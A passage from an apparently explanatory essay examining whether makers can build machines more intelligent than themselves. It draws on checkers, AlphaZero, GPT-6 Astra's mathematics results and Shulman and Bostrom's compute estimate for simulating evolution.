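This argument is better than the original, but recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. Few people can quickly work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 × 97 does. Lean can check a proof that no mathematician had thought of, and a checkers program can be trained using only the results of its games. The problem is more serious where no reliable check exists, such as when judging whether a policy will turn out to be wise in 50 years. People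 might train a machine to give answers that look wise to them, and be unable to tell whether it had become wiser than they are. This is a practical difficulty, not a proof that a maker can't build something more intelligent than itself. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a judge, since animals either survived or didn't.

### Skill at a task is not general intelligence

The intelligence claim is about general intelligence, and a machine can be far better than its makers at one task without being more intelligent than they are. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than the engineers who designed it. AlphaZero could play chess, shogi and Go, but it needed a separately trained network for each game, and none of those networks could write text.

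Mathematics is a broader test than chess because different problems need different methods. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, gave GPT-6 Astra ten problems in fields from geometry to statistics. Astra solved seven, and a system that combined it with additional software solved nine, though reviewers thought only four of Astra's ten answers gave adequate credit to earlier work. But success in mathematics is little evidence that a system could run a school or notice that a friend is upset.

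If Astra is better than its makers at some kinds of problem and worse at others, neither is clearly more intelligent, and there may be no correct way to rank them. The clearest counterexample to the restricted claim would be a machine that is at least as good as its makers at every kind of intellectual task and better at some. None of these tests shows that such a machine exists.

But the narrower cases undermine the main reason for believing the restricted claim, that makers can't give a machine an ability they lack. Samuel gave his program more skill at checkers than he had, and DeepMind's researchers did the same for chess. Anyone who accepts this but still holds the claim has to explain why general intelligence differs from each of the skills that contribute to it. The lack of a reliable test for general intelligence is one possible reason, but it makes the task harder rather than impossible.

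### How much did other people contribute?

GPT-6 Astra learned from the writing of an enormous number of people, and in Epoch AI's test it could also consult a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It therefore seems wrong to compare it only with OpenAI's staff. If everyone whose work it used helped make it, the restricted claim requires only that Astra be no more intelligent than all of them combined.

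Mathematicians have found their own ideas in the new proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found this technique, and two papers that use it, in the October solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be more different. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

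Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it can be hard to tell how new a solution is. Many solutions combine existing ideas in a new way, and even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. But Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that mathematicians soon solved other important problems with related techniques.

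Human mathematicians also depend on other people's work. Sauer's technique came from an existing field, and another mathematician extended one of his papers. We don't usually conclude that his teachers and everyone he has read must be more intelligent than he is. If we count every source of a learner's knowledge as part of its maker, then human mathematicians have thousands of makers, and the restricted claim becomes much weaker, because it no longer rules out a machine that is more intelligent than every individual person, including each of the engineers who built it.

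AlphaZero avoids most of this objection because it didn't learn from human games or use any of the conclusions people had reached over centuries about how to play chess well. Its makers relied on other people's research into learning and search, but those researchers couldn't have beaten it at chess either, alone or as a team.

### Could people match evolution's search?

Evolution shows that a process can produce human-level intelligence without being intelligent, but people may not be able to do the same in any reasonable time. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered what it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence on computers. They used a figure of about 10²⁵ for the number of neurons alive at one time, most of them in insects and other small animals. Simulating that many neurons for a billion years, with 1,000 calculations a second for each, would take about

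10²⁵ × 10³ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴⁴ calculations.

The largest AI training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the simulation would need around 600 million billion times as many. This estimate leaves out the bodies and surroundings that the animals would need.

Engineers don't have to repeat all of evolution, because it wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Most of it produced other traits, such as resistance to disease, and most animals with neurons have done well without becoming much cleverer. Turing pointed out in 1950 that the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage. An experimenter can find the cause of a weakness and think of a change that might correct it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

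Modern training methods also use more information than natural selection does. Natural selection depends on which animals left offspring, which reveals very little about what was wrong with the others, while gradients can guide changes to billions of weights after every batch of examples. People can also start with what evolution and culture have already produced, including the structure of brains and the written record.

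These advantages make evolution's total a poor estimate of the work people would have to do, but we can't infer from them how much work remains. AlphaZero's four hours are not much help either, because a machine can't practice running a hospital 44 million times.

Evolution's success doesn't show that the task is easy either. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, the people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligent life were common. Shulman and Bostrom therefore argue that we can learn very little from our own existence about how hard it is to evolve human-level intelligence. Octopuses provide some independent evidence, because they can solve difficult problems even though their last common ancestor with us was probably a simple worm-like creature with few such abilities. But as far as we know, human-level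 intelligence has evolved only once.
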